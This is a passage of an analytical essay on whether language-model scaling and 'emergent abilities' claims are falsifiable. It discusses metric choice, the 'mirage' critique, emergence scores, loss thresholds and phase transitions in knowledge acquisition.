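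The number of parameters is a poor guide to VC dimension. The functions sin(ωx) have a single parameter, ω, but their VC dimension is infinite because, for any number of suitably placed points, ω can be chosen to give any pattern of positive and negative values.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that some evidence supports the compression hypothesis. They cite OthelloGPT's internal board and a study in which language models did vector arithmetic on representations of colours. They conclude that models sometimes build something that looks like a simulation "when one squints at it". The optimist's argument also requires that such structures develop as the loss falls, but they found little research on how a model's complexity changes during training.

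Loss may also fall for reasons unrelated to modelling the world. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* offers a geometric explanation of part of the curve. A language model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so the representations interfere with one another. The loss from this interference is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions (the model's width), so doubling the width halves it. This explanation is compatible with the compression hypothesis. But if it is right, part of the smooth decline would occur whatever the features represented, so the curve alone is weak evidence for a world model.

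The fourth step assumes that a model that gets better at predicting text also gets better at what people want from it. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge says he thinks this is true of weak models but gradually becomes less true as models improve. A model trained on general web text learns forum styles and celebrity gossip long before it learns any serious mathematics, because mathematics is rare there. Developers get around this by choosing training data closer to the skills they want. Millidge, who describes much of the essay as a practitioner's impressions, believes this choice of data largely explains why some small recent models are more capable than huge ones from a few years ago. If he is right, better data produced some of the abilities that people attribute to scale.

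### Two scaling hypotheses

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two claims that optimists often treat as one. The weak scaling hypothesis is that test loss falls as a power law of training compute. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear, unpredictably, as the loss falls. Neither is related to weak or strong emergence. Gwern uses "weak scaling hypothesis" differently, for the view he attributed to DeepMind that researchers must invent the right algorithms piece by piece before scaling them.

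They consider the weak scaling hypothesis falsifiable, because a loss curve that flattened as compute grew would refute it. They also call it uninteresting. If lower loss had no connection with what models can do, few people would care whether the power law held.

"Uninteresting" is a little harsh, because engineers use the law, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin explain, to choose a model's size and the amount of data before paying for a large training run. The hypothesis is also easier to protect from refutation than they suggest. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that C is best read as "logical compute", an abstraction that leaves out many details of how a system does the work. This may explain why the same law fits very different systems. But a developer whose model did worse than the law predicted could then say that the run had delivered less logical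 compute than planned. The hypothesis is testable only if someone measures C independently of the loss.

They mainly criticize the strong scaling hypothesis, which they call unfalsifiable because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model has no new abilities, an optimist can say that they will appear later, or that different ones will. Without such details, they write, researchers can test little except the idea that ever larger models may have new abilities.

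They contrast this with cognitive science, where some researchers also call human abilities emergent. Those researchers start with an ability people are known to have, such as language, and ask whether simple processing units could produce it. Their opponents explain the same ability by symbol manipulation. Evidence can count against either explanation because both sides agree on what needs explaining.

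### Whether the tests measure an ability

An optimist could reply by naming an ability in advance, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that we know how to test for one. Psychologists trust tests of human reasoning partly because people who do well on one tend to do well on others, which suggests the tests measure a common faculty. Commentators have reported IQ scores of 150 for GPT-4 and 100 for Claude 3. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call such scores effectively meaningless, because the models' results lacked the correlations that would show the tests were measuring general intelligence.

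The problem is similar for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Tests of it make sense for humans and other great apes, because cooperation and competition within the group mattered in their evolution, and results on different tests correlate. Language models have no such history. An optimist's reply that predicting conversations forces a model to simulate the speakers' minds would assume the compression hypothesis, which the test was partly supposed to support.

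Rushing and Gomez-Lavin do not conclude that models lack these abilities. Things were hot or cold before anyone invented the thermometer.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's criticism is strong against claims about intelligence or understanding, but it matters less for claims about tasks. Someone who predicts that a model will write a program that passes a given set of checks does not need a theory of the faculty behind it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin allow for this when they say that cognitive ability is ultimately shown by reliable success in action. An optimist can therefore make a testable claim by talking about tasks, but the claim will no longer be directly about understanding.

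### Making the claim refutable

In place of "new abilities will appear", an optimist could say something of this form:

*By date D, a model trained with at most C operations, using methods known today, will score at least p on test T.*

This claim has a date as well as a limit on compute, so its supporters can't wait indefinitely for it to come true. The date also makes the claim a forecast about investment, since it's possible that nobody will pay for such a model by then. An optimist who wants to be judged only on what scale can do should add that the claim remains untested if nobody does.

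The choice of T can matter more than anything else. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A casual reader might think the two descriptions refer to the same event.

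In 2020, Gwern made a nearly testable claim. He estimated from graphs that benchmarks such as WinoGrande, which tests commonsense reasoning about pronouns, would "fall" by the time models had 10 trillion parameters. The estimate includes benchmarks and a model size, and lacks only a passing score and a date. But he also wrote of reasoning and other desirable traits, "If the ingredients are there, it's going to happen." No result could refute that sentence, because if the traits didn't appear, it would follow that an ingredient was missing.

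Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want optimists to predict the exact abilities that will emerge. Such predictions would make the optimists' claim falsifiable, but less specific ones would too. Suppose an optimist lists 100 tasks on which current models do no better than chance, and predicts that a model with ten times the compute will beat chance on at least 20 of them. This prediction could easily turn out false, even though it doesn't specify which abilities will appear.

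The word "unpredictably" makes a separate claim. If someone correctly forecasts that a particular ability will appear at a particular scale, and has a good enough record to rule out luck, then that ability was predictable. Strictly speaking, this makes the strong scaling hypothesis falsifiable after all, because a claim with two parts is false if either part is false. But an optimist would hardly mind this refutation. It would not affect the claim that new abilities will keep appearing, and successful forecasts would actually support that claim. An optimist who wants to make such forecasts has good reason to drop "unpredictably" from the hypothesis.

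Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also recommend preregistration, which means publishing the design, hypotheses and planned analysis of an experiment before running it. This would make it harder to choose the ability or the metric after seeing the results.

### When a model falls short: more scale

An optimist whose prediction fails can say that the model was too small. Gwern wrote that GPT-2 had limited ability to learn new tasks from examples because it was apparently too small or too shallow, or perhaps had not been trained long enough. He wrote this after GPT-3 had already succeeded, so his explanation predicted nothing new.

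Amodei gave a more recent version in his interview with Patel. By then, developers were putting much of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that score well. Patel asked why companies were building special exercises to teach models to use particular programs if the models could learn as people do. Amodei replied that this training had started with narrow tasks such as mathematics contests, and that models would generalise more as the range of tasks grew. He had seen the same thing with ordinary text, where OpenAI's GPT-1, trained mostly on fiction, generalised poorly and GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, did much better.

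The precedent gives this reply some weight. The reply is also testable, because it implies that models trained on a wider range of tasks should improve on tasks outside that range. But Amodei did not say how wide the range had to be, so a defender could respond to any failure by saying that the training needed more variety.

Elsewhere in the interview, he committed himself further by putting the probability of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He said he might be wrong if models mastered tasks with checkable results, such as coding, but didn't fully carry this over to tasks like planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also listed events that could delay everything, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories. Because he stated these exceptions in advance, they are much less suspect than exceptions added after a prediction fails.

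Saying that an ability needs more scale also becomes less informative as the required scale grows. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more compute to give a boost similar to a new GPT generation. Ord inferred this from a few public charts of OpenAI's o-series models, and better training methods could lower the figure. But if an ability required that much compute, nobody could afford to test the claim that scale would produce it.

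### When a model falls short: unused ability

Optimists can also say that a model has an ability but poor elicitation kept it from showing in the test. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that people use to bring out what a model can do. Gwern, for example, blamed some of GPT-3's poor benchmark results on bad prompts and on how its input was split into tokens.

This explanation is legitimate if it predicts that the same model will do better under other conditions. When Patel said in 2023 that models seemed bad at multi-step reasoning, Sutskever answered that they were bad at it only when they could not "think out loud". Anyone could check this by letting a model write out its intermediate steps. He also predicted that better models and special training would improve performance significantly.

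Sutskever's prediction about special training succeeded. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came entirely from training after the initial text-prediction stage, much of it reinforcement learning. This does not show that the ability was already in the base model, because the extra training may have created it. A claim that an ability is hidden therefore needs to set a limit on how much training people can use to reveal it.

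A related argument in 2025 and 2026 was about why models, if they are so capable, had not replaced more workers. A common answer was that new technology takes time to spread. Patel calls this "cope". He points out that companies hire people all the time, and that a model should be easier to bring in than a person because it can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. He concludes that the models lack abilities the work requires.

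Amodei defended the slow-adoption explanation by pointing out that individual developers and start-ups adopt Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, many months before large companies do. They all use the same product, so its abilities cannot explain the difference, but legal reviews and security permissions can. This is good evidence that adoption takes time even when the ability is there. It does not show that slow adoption accounts for the whole gap, and Patel's argument still applies to jobs in which even small firms without these hurdles find little use for the models.

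### What counts as scale

Changing the meaning of "scale" can also protect the hypothesis from refutation. One early change was legitimate. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers advised developers to spend most of any additional compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's researchers concluded that model size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportion, which implied that a smaller model trained on more text could beat a larger one with the same compute. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher after training on more than four times as much text, according to DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), a summary of an essay by the researcher Lilian Weng.

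Since then, Millidge notes, people have also applied the word "scale" to data quality, reinforcement learning, and the computation a model uses while answering. He thinks clear scaling laws exist only for the loss on a fixed kind of text, as a function of model size and the amount of data. Improving data quality or using more reinforcement learning or computation usually helps too, but people tend to speak as if the same laws covered these gains.

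Patel makes the complaint more sharply in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, accusing optimists of "laundering the prestige" of the old scaling laws. Training on text had followed a clean trend over many orders of magnitude of compute, but he knew of no well-fitted public trend for reinforcement learning. Two months later, Amodei replied to a similar challenge that companies had published such results. In mathematics contests, a model's score rises in proportion to the logarithm of its training time, and he said Anthropic saw the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks. A relationship like this can support a claim about scale because a longer training run could contradict it. However, it covers only the tasks on which someone has measured it, and it does not describe the loss on ordinary text.

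Computation at answer time also needs its own curve. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* summarises Ord's argument that the returns here are logarithmic too, so each further gain of the same size multiplies the cost. The summary adds, as a possible exception, that an answer that costs $100,000 to compute might solve an open research problem that a $100 answer could not, and a smooth average would not reveal this in advance.

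People disagree about whether the success of reinforcement learning supports scaling. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) that he "wouldn't even call it scaling". He also doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

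Amodei, by contrast, says he has held the same hypothesis since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He recalls that it listed seven things that matter, including compute, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, and an objective that can keep scaling, for which reinforcement learning was one candidate. If he recalls correctly, he did not add reinforcement learning after the fact. But a defender of the hypothesis could still blame a disappointing model on any of the seven factors. His claim that clever new techniques matter very little is easier to refute, because a new technique that produced a large gain with all seven factors unchanged would count against it.

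## How the choice of metric creates or removes a jump

An optimist who names a test and a limit on compute still has to say how to score the answers. The same answers can show a sudden jump under one scoring rule and a gradual rise under another. Since 2023, much of the argument over emergent abilities has been about which result to believe.

### The evidence from 2022

Wei and colleagues drew mainly on published results for five families of language models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They plotted scores against training compute and looked for tasks where scores stayed near chance up to some scale, then rose well above chance. Many of the tasks came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. Two members of the team sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by hand and admitted that deciding what counted as "near chance" took some judgement.

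The often-cited figure of 137 emergent abilities comes from *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a blog post by the lead author, Jason Wei. It lists 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 subjects from the multiple-choice exam of Hendrycks and colleagues, seven other tasks, and twelve techniques that help only models above a certain size. The total depends on how one counts. All 51 exam subjects come from Chinchilla models taking the same exam, and 44 of them emerged in the step from 7 to 70 billion parameters. If the gain in that step came partly from one skill, such as matching an answer to its letter, the list may count that skill dozens of times.

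The best-known example is GPT-3's score on three-digit addition, which was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80.2% at 175 billion. The last figure comes from OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Wei lists the ability as emerging at 13 billion parameters, where the model still got 92% of the sums wrong. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares single abilities like this one to daily weather, and overall loss to seasonal averages, which are easier to predict.

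Wei and colleagues also raised the main objection to their own evidence, warning that scoring a long answer as either right or wrong "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They checked this by measuring the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped. The loss was already improving in the smaller models, whose official scores were near chance. They still thought all-or-nothing scoring was an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only has to pick one of a few options.

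### Why long answers seem to arrive suddenly

In 2023, the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this warning into a mathematical model in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* The paper assumes that a language model gets each token of an n-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of getting the whole answer right is then pⁿ.

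They compared this with a score that gives partial credit. Token edit distance is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the answer has the right length, this is roughly the number of wrong tokens, which is n(1 − p) on average. For an answer of ten tokens, the two scores are:

| Probability p of getting each token right | Accuracy, p¹⁰ | Expected edit distance, 10(1 − p) |
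|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 removes four of the five expected errors and increases accuracy from almost nothing to 35%. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one more error but increases accuracy by another 55 points. Most of the progress therefore appears to come at the end when measured by accuracy, but at the beginning when measured by edit distance.

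The loss on a single token is L = −ln p, so p = e^(−L) and accuracy on the whole answer is e^(−nL). Suppose that L falls smoothly with scale as a power law, L = (N/c)^(−a), where N is the number of parameters and a and c are positive constants. Accuracy is still below 1% when nL is 5. It reaches 37% when nL is 1, and 90% when nL is about 0.1.

Accuracy on longer answers therefore starts to rise sharply at larger scales. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) calculates that an item with k parts needs k^(1/a) times the scale of a one-part item to reach the same accuracy. If a were 0.5, a ten-token answer would need 100 times as many parameters as a one-token answer.

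The same formula gives long and short answers curves of the same shape and steepness on the usual graph, where model size is on a logarithmic axis. The long answer's curve is only further to the right. For an answer of any length, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as the loss falls by a factor of about 22. Short answers may look smoother in published graphs because even the smallest models tested are part of the way up the curve.

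The addition scores fit this model fairly well. An accuracy of 1% corresponds to an nL of 4.6, and 8% to 2.5. Extending the power law through those two points gives 72% accuracy at 175 billion parameters, where GPT-3 scored 80%. If the true score at 6 billion was 0.5% instead of 1%, the formula gives 81%. This calculation uses hindsight and three rounded numbers, so it's weak evidence that anyone could have forecast the result. But it shows how a rise from 8% to 80% can be both real and predictable.

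### Where the formula goes wrong

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that real errors are neither independent nor equally likely at every token. They use the formula because its curves look like the published ones.

Other researchers have since applied the same idea to long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) assumes that a model has the same chance of getting each step right and never corrects a mistake. A model that gets 99% of steps right then has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of finishing about 693. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that AI agents' performance on one set of research-engineering tasks was explained by a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. He left open whether this would hold for other tasks.

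*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tested the assumption that p is constant, using chains of simple arithmetic in which each step needs the result of the one before. The 24-step chains were the first halves of the 48-step chains, so if p were constant, a model would get those 24 steps right equally often in both. In one pilot experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it went on to 48. So pⁿ explains why all-or-nothing scores lag behind per-step accuracy, but its estimate of the gap can be well off.

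### Three kinds of test

Schaeffer and colleagues began with GPT-3 and its relatives, which anyone could query. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with model size when the correct answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the improvement was gradual.

They also wrote more questions, because a small test cannot detect a small ability. A model with a true accuracy of 0.001 has about a 90% chance of getting nothing right on a test of 100 questions, so it will probably score the same as a model with no ability. With enough questions, every model they tried scored above chance. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, at roughly the rate that pⁿ implies.

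They next looked at BIG-Bench as a whole. If jumps reflected changes in the models, they should appear under all reasonable metrics. But they appeared under at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-labelled data, over 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

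The second of these explains how a multiple-choice score can jump even though there is no long answer. If a question has two options and the probability of the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the grade goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and that probability, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to Brier scores for LaMDA, the jumps they had picked out disappeared.

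This is good evidence that the metric matters, but the 92% is hard to interpret on its own. If most BIG-Bench tasks use one of those two metrics, most jumps will appear under them whatever causes the jumps. The LaMDA comparison is also small. Berti and colleagues count three tasks in it and point out that one, matching Swahili proverbs to English ones, had shown no jump under the original metric either.

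Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single images but jumped when scored on getting several in a row right.

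These experiments prove that a choice of metric is enough to produce a jump, but they cannot show that it produced any particular jump in a language model. The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less careful in an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The article also treats the finding as grounds for worrying less about AI safety, which is a separate inference.

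### A score for suddenness

To look for jumps across all of BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues needed a number that measures how sudden a rise is. They used one that the creators of BIG-Bench had proposed:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared difference between neighbouring models)

The sign is positive if the model with the highest result is larger than the one with the lowest. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the same formula under its original name, "breakthroughness".

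Berti and colleagues work through an example with four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The differences are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median squared difference is 100 and its square root is 10. Dividing the range of 85 points by 10 gives an emergence score of 8.5. They object that Schaeffer and colleagues were too strict in counting only scores above 100 as jumps. They suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify, but their own example falls below 20. Schaeffer and colleagues give no cut-off where they define the score. They say that a high value only suggests emergence, so they also used Wei's labels.

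The choice of cut-off may matter less than what the formula measures. The formula compares the whole rise with a typical step, so a rise that is small in absolute terms can still get a high score. Five models that score 25%, 25.1%, 25%, 25.1% and 27% get an emergence score of 20, more than twice that of the four models above, although the largest model scores only two points higher than the smallest.

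The formula also works badly with few models. GPT-3's addition accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% get an emergence score of about 1.5, while a steady rise of 0%, 40% and 80% gets 2. With only three sizes, a steadier rise gets a higher score. Families with many sizes, such as the thirteen LaMDA models, avoid this problem, but comparing emergence scores between families is unreliable without checking how many models each one has.

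### What counts as nearly right

Partial credit requires a decision about which mistakes are small. Berti and colleagues think edit distance is a poor measure of this for arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has one wrong digit, so its edit distance is 1, but it is off by 7,000. An answer of 9699 is off by only 25 but has an edit distance of 3, so edit distance ranks it below 2724.

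In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei objects more generally that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else. Perhaps 37 is closer than −2.591, but he sees no use in giving it partial credit and no principled way to decide how much. This would count against numerical distance as well as edit distance. Wei accepts that a smoother metric would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict exact accuracy, but when he wrote the post in 2023, he knew of no substantial evidence that they could.

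Both objections are about what the metric is for. Edit distance is a poor measure of whether someone can rely on a model's sums. It may still be a good way to detect that a model is starting to learn addition, because a model is very unlikely to get three digits out of four right by luck.

The axes of a graph can have the same effect as a change of metric. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy on their larger set of questions with a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up as much space as one from 0.1% to 1%. Berti and colleagues object that this axis partly explains why the curves look smooth. On the longer sums and products, accuracy still rose from below 10% to nearly 100% between the middle-sized models and the largest. Berti and colleagues also criticize Schaeffer and colleagues for saying that their formula "qualitatively" matches the data without giving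 error bounds or a statistical test.

Sceptics have said that the jumps exist only because researchers plot model size on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Wei redrew one of the 2022 graphs with a linear axis and could still see the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He defends the logarithmic axis because developers typically make each model several times larger than the last. PaLM, for instance, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

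Wei accepts that the curve might look continuous with more models in between, but he considers this irrelevant because nobody could extrapolate the later rise from the flat part.

### The Korean reasoning test

Another way to look for gradual progress is to score each step of a solution separately. For *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, Son, Ko and Choi (2025) wrote a program that generates questions about Korean culture with worked solutions. Half of the 100 questions ask for a date, which requires a model to identify a holiday, shift the date and convert between the solar and lunar calendars. The other half ask for a person's zodiac animal, which the model must infer from clues about ages and polite forms of speech. The date questions take five steps and the zodiac questions up to seven.

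Twenty models attempted the questions. GPT-4o, one of the 20, also judged the solutions and identified the first step at which each wrong one failed. Models trained with fewer than 2 × 10²⁵ operations answered almost no questions correctly, and scores rose sharply above that point.

Son and colleagues then set aside the five best models and fitted a straight line to the other models' results at each step. The lines predicted how the best models would do at every intermediate step, but not at the final one. The final step of the zodiac questions is a simple division, which seemed unlikely to be an emergent ability. Son and colleagues therefore suggested that the jump came from errors accumulating across the steps.

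Their own detailed results make this doubtful. The score for each step is the share of questions on which a model has made no mistake up to that point. The intermediate scores therefore already reflect accumulating errors, yet the straight lines predicted them well, so something else must distinguish the final step.

The weaker models seem to have been unable to do the calendar conversion in the date questions. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, reached the last step without a mistake on 14 of the 50 questions and got none of them right. OpenAI's o1-mini reached it on 16 and also got none right, while DeepSeek-V3 reached it on 20 and got 16 right. If errors had built up at a steady rate, the weaker models would have failed only some of these questions at the last step.

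The zodiac results are less clear. GPT-4o, o1 and o1-mini lost no questions at the final division, while the smaller Qwen2.5-14B got through it on 6 of 14. The numbers are small, and each score depends on the judge having found the right step. Still, they suggest that the models differ at that step, which the all-or-nothing score alone would not have shown.

Son and colleagues expect that splitting the problems into even smaller steps would show steady progress throughout. They could test this by publishing the smaller steps before running the models. Otherwise, if one of the new steps also showed a jump, a defender of the prediction could always say it needed splitting again.

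### How "mirage" and "leap" lose their content

People can avoid refutation in the same way whenever they choose the metric after seeing the results. GPT-3's three addition scores, 1%, 8% and 80%, can be plotted as almost any shape. If we replace each score with its rank, we get 1, 2 and 3, which is an even rise. If we score each model as pass or fail instead, the ability appears at 175 billion parameters with a pass mark of 50%, but at 13 billion with a pass mark of 5%.

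The choice of metric can have this effect on any task, not just addition. Replacing scores with their ranks turns any rising sequence into a straight line. A pass mark turns it into a step, as long as the mark is between the lowest and highest scores. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* proves that this happens even if the underlying score rises in arbitrarily small increments. We can tell from the resulting jump where the score crossed the mark, but not how fast it was rising.

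For practically every rise in performance, it is true that some metric shows it as smooth and that some metric shows it as a leap. Both are existence claims, which a failed search cannot refute, and in this case a suitable metric is easy to find. A critic of emergence who sees a jump in edit distance can switch to log-probability, and then to a logarithmic axis, while an enthusiast who sees a smooth curve can raise the pass mark.

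*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that metric choice explains some jumps, but that others persist under continuous metrics. Such a result counts against someone who said beforehand which continuous metric would remove the jump, but not against someone who says only that a suitable metric must exist.

Large collections of tests make the problem worse. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some would show a jump by chance. They put the number at about a million, but their own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to 88,000, which is still far more than enough for the warning to hold.

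### Fixing the metric in advance

The remedy is to choose the metric before seeing the scores and to justify it by what people want to know. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes this point about a different question, whether the gap between rich and poor developers' models is growing. The answer may depend entirely on the metric, so an analyst first has to judge which metric is appropriate.

All-or-nothing scoring is often right if people want to use a model's answer as it stands, since a bank account number with one wrong digit is useless. Partial credit makes more sense for a translation, which may still be worth having with one wrong word. If people want to forecast what the next model will do, Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics, or a very large number of questions if only exact answers matter. They acknowledge that the best metric may depend on human preferences,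 and that they know of no research on whether people's judgements of quality have thresholds.

GPT-3's arithmetic became reliable enough to be of some use only at the largest model size, but it had already been improving across the smaller sizes. Two people with different purposes can therefore describe the change differently and both be right. Their descriptions conflict only if one of them insists that a single metric shows what really happened.

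"Smooth" and "sudden" need definitions too, even after the metric is chosen. Someone who believes that an apparent jump in addition is a mirage could predict that, on 10,000 new three-digit sums, the share of correct digits will never rise by more than 15 percentage points when the number of parameters doubles. One larger rise would refute the prediction. The prediction has to specify the doubling, because otherwise they could explain away any jump by asking for more models of intermediate size.

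Someone who believes in a leap needs to be equally definite about the word "unpredictable". "Nobody could have forecast this" is no better than "some metric makes it smooth", because there is always another method of forecasting that nobody has tried. The claim becomes testable if it names the method: *a pⁿ curve fitted to models below 10 billion parameters will miss the accuracy of the 100-billion model by at least 20 points.*

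*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks, such as varying the prompts, removing the worked examples from the input, and looking separately at easy and hard questions. A jump that persists across all of these is better evidence of a change in the model than one that appears under a single setup. But the checks also add choices, and anyone who makes those choices after seeing the curve can again get the shape they want.

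## Whether jumps persist under continuous metrics and can be forecast

The 2022 definition of an emergent ability by Wei and colleagues combines two claims, that performance jumps and that nobody could have extrapolated the jump from smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a scoring rule alone can produce a jump. But some jumps may have other causes and still be easy to forecast, so the two claims need separate tests.

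A few tasks looked like exceptions from the start because Wei's team saw scores on them rise sharply even when answers could earn partial credit. Berti and colleagues list four, including French-to-English translation and transcription into the phonetic alphabet.

### A threshold in the training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by training loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on twelve benchmarks.

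On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU (the multiple-choice exam of Hendrycks and colleagues), the Chinese exam C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these four, all three models stayed near chance until their loss reached about 2.2, and then their scores climbed. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, which stayed close to chance on the same four benchmarks.

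To test whether all-or-nothing scoring had caused the flat stretch, they rescored the two exams with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score (here the sum of the squared errors over all four options). The turning point remained under both.

The Brier score improved before the turning point, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the exam. A model that always puts 100% on option A scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it is wrong, which averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half the error, although neither model has learned anything about the questions. The models in the study did better than 0.75 only once the loss had fallen below the threshold.

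They make a similar objection to an earlier study by Xia and colleagues, which measured the probability models assigned to the correct options in BIG-Bench and found smooth improvement on almost every task. The wrong options were also becoming more probable. If the correct option goes from 2% to 4% while a wrong one goes from 3% to 6%, the correct option's probability doubles, but the model still picks the wrong answer.

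These results count against the view that a suitable continuous metric will always reveal early progress. They are weaker evidence for a leap, because the scores climbed gradually after the threshold. Scores on the mathematics problems may also have started flat because Du and colleagues graded only exact answers. Models have since nearly solved these problems (Berti and colleagues report 96.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so the shape of the curve now matters more than the scores.

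An optimist can cite the study as a case where real improvement followed a long run of chance-level results. It does not imply that the next flat curve will also rise, and Du and colleagues say new tipping points are not guaranteed at larger scales. The figure of 2.2 does not carry over to another developer's models, because the loss depends on the training text and how the developer divides it into tokens.

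### Facts that a model learns all at once

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found much sharper changes. They mixed invented biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, into ordinary web text, trained models on the mixture, and asked the models for the facts.

When Gu and colleagues trained models on text that included 320,000 biographies, the smallest models remembered almost none of them. Above a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. Accuracy also jumped as the share of biographies in the training text increased. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on a larger set of 1.28 million biographies, scored near zero when biographies made up 30% of the text and 80% when they made up 40%. More training did not remove the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model whose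 text was 20% biographies still scored near zero after seeing each one about 3,000 times. The transitions also appeared in validation loss, a continuous metric.

Gu and colleagues explain this by treating a model as something with limited storage that it uses wherever it reduces the loss most. Let r be the share of biographies in the text and p the frequency of each fact within them. One more unit of storage spent on biographies then reduces the total loss by r·p. Suppose the loss on web text follows a power law in the model's capacity M, with constants A and α. An extra unit spent on web text reduces the total loss by (1 − r)·A·α·M^(−α−1), which shrinks as the model grows. A small model therefore does best to spend everything on web text. The biographies become worth storing only when the two gains are equal:

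(1 − r)·A·α·M^(−α−1) = r·p

Because every fact in the set is equally common, they all become worth storing at the same point.

If this explanation is right, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should fall in proportion to M^(−(α+1)). Gu and colleagues measured α on web text as 0.283, which gives a predicted exponent of 1.283, and they observed 1.152. At the predicted exponent, a model ten times larger should be able to learn facts about 19 times rarer, while the measured figure was about 14. The rise is therefore fairly predictable, even though it is sudden.

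The theory also implies that a model may learn more from a smaller set of biographies, because each one then comes up more often. This held when Gu and colleagues tested it. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 40% when they discarded 44% of the 1.28 million biographies, but stayed near zero when they discarded only 37.5%.

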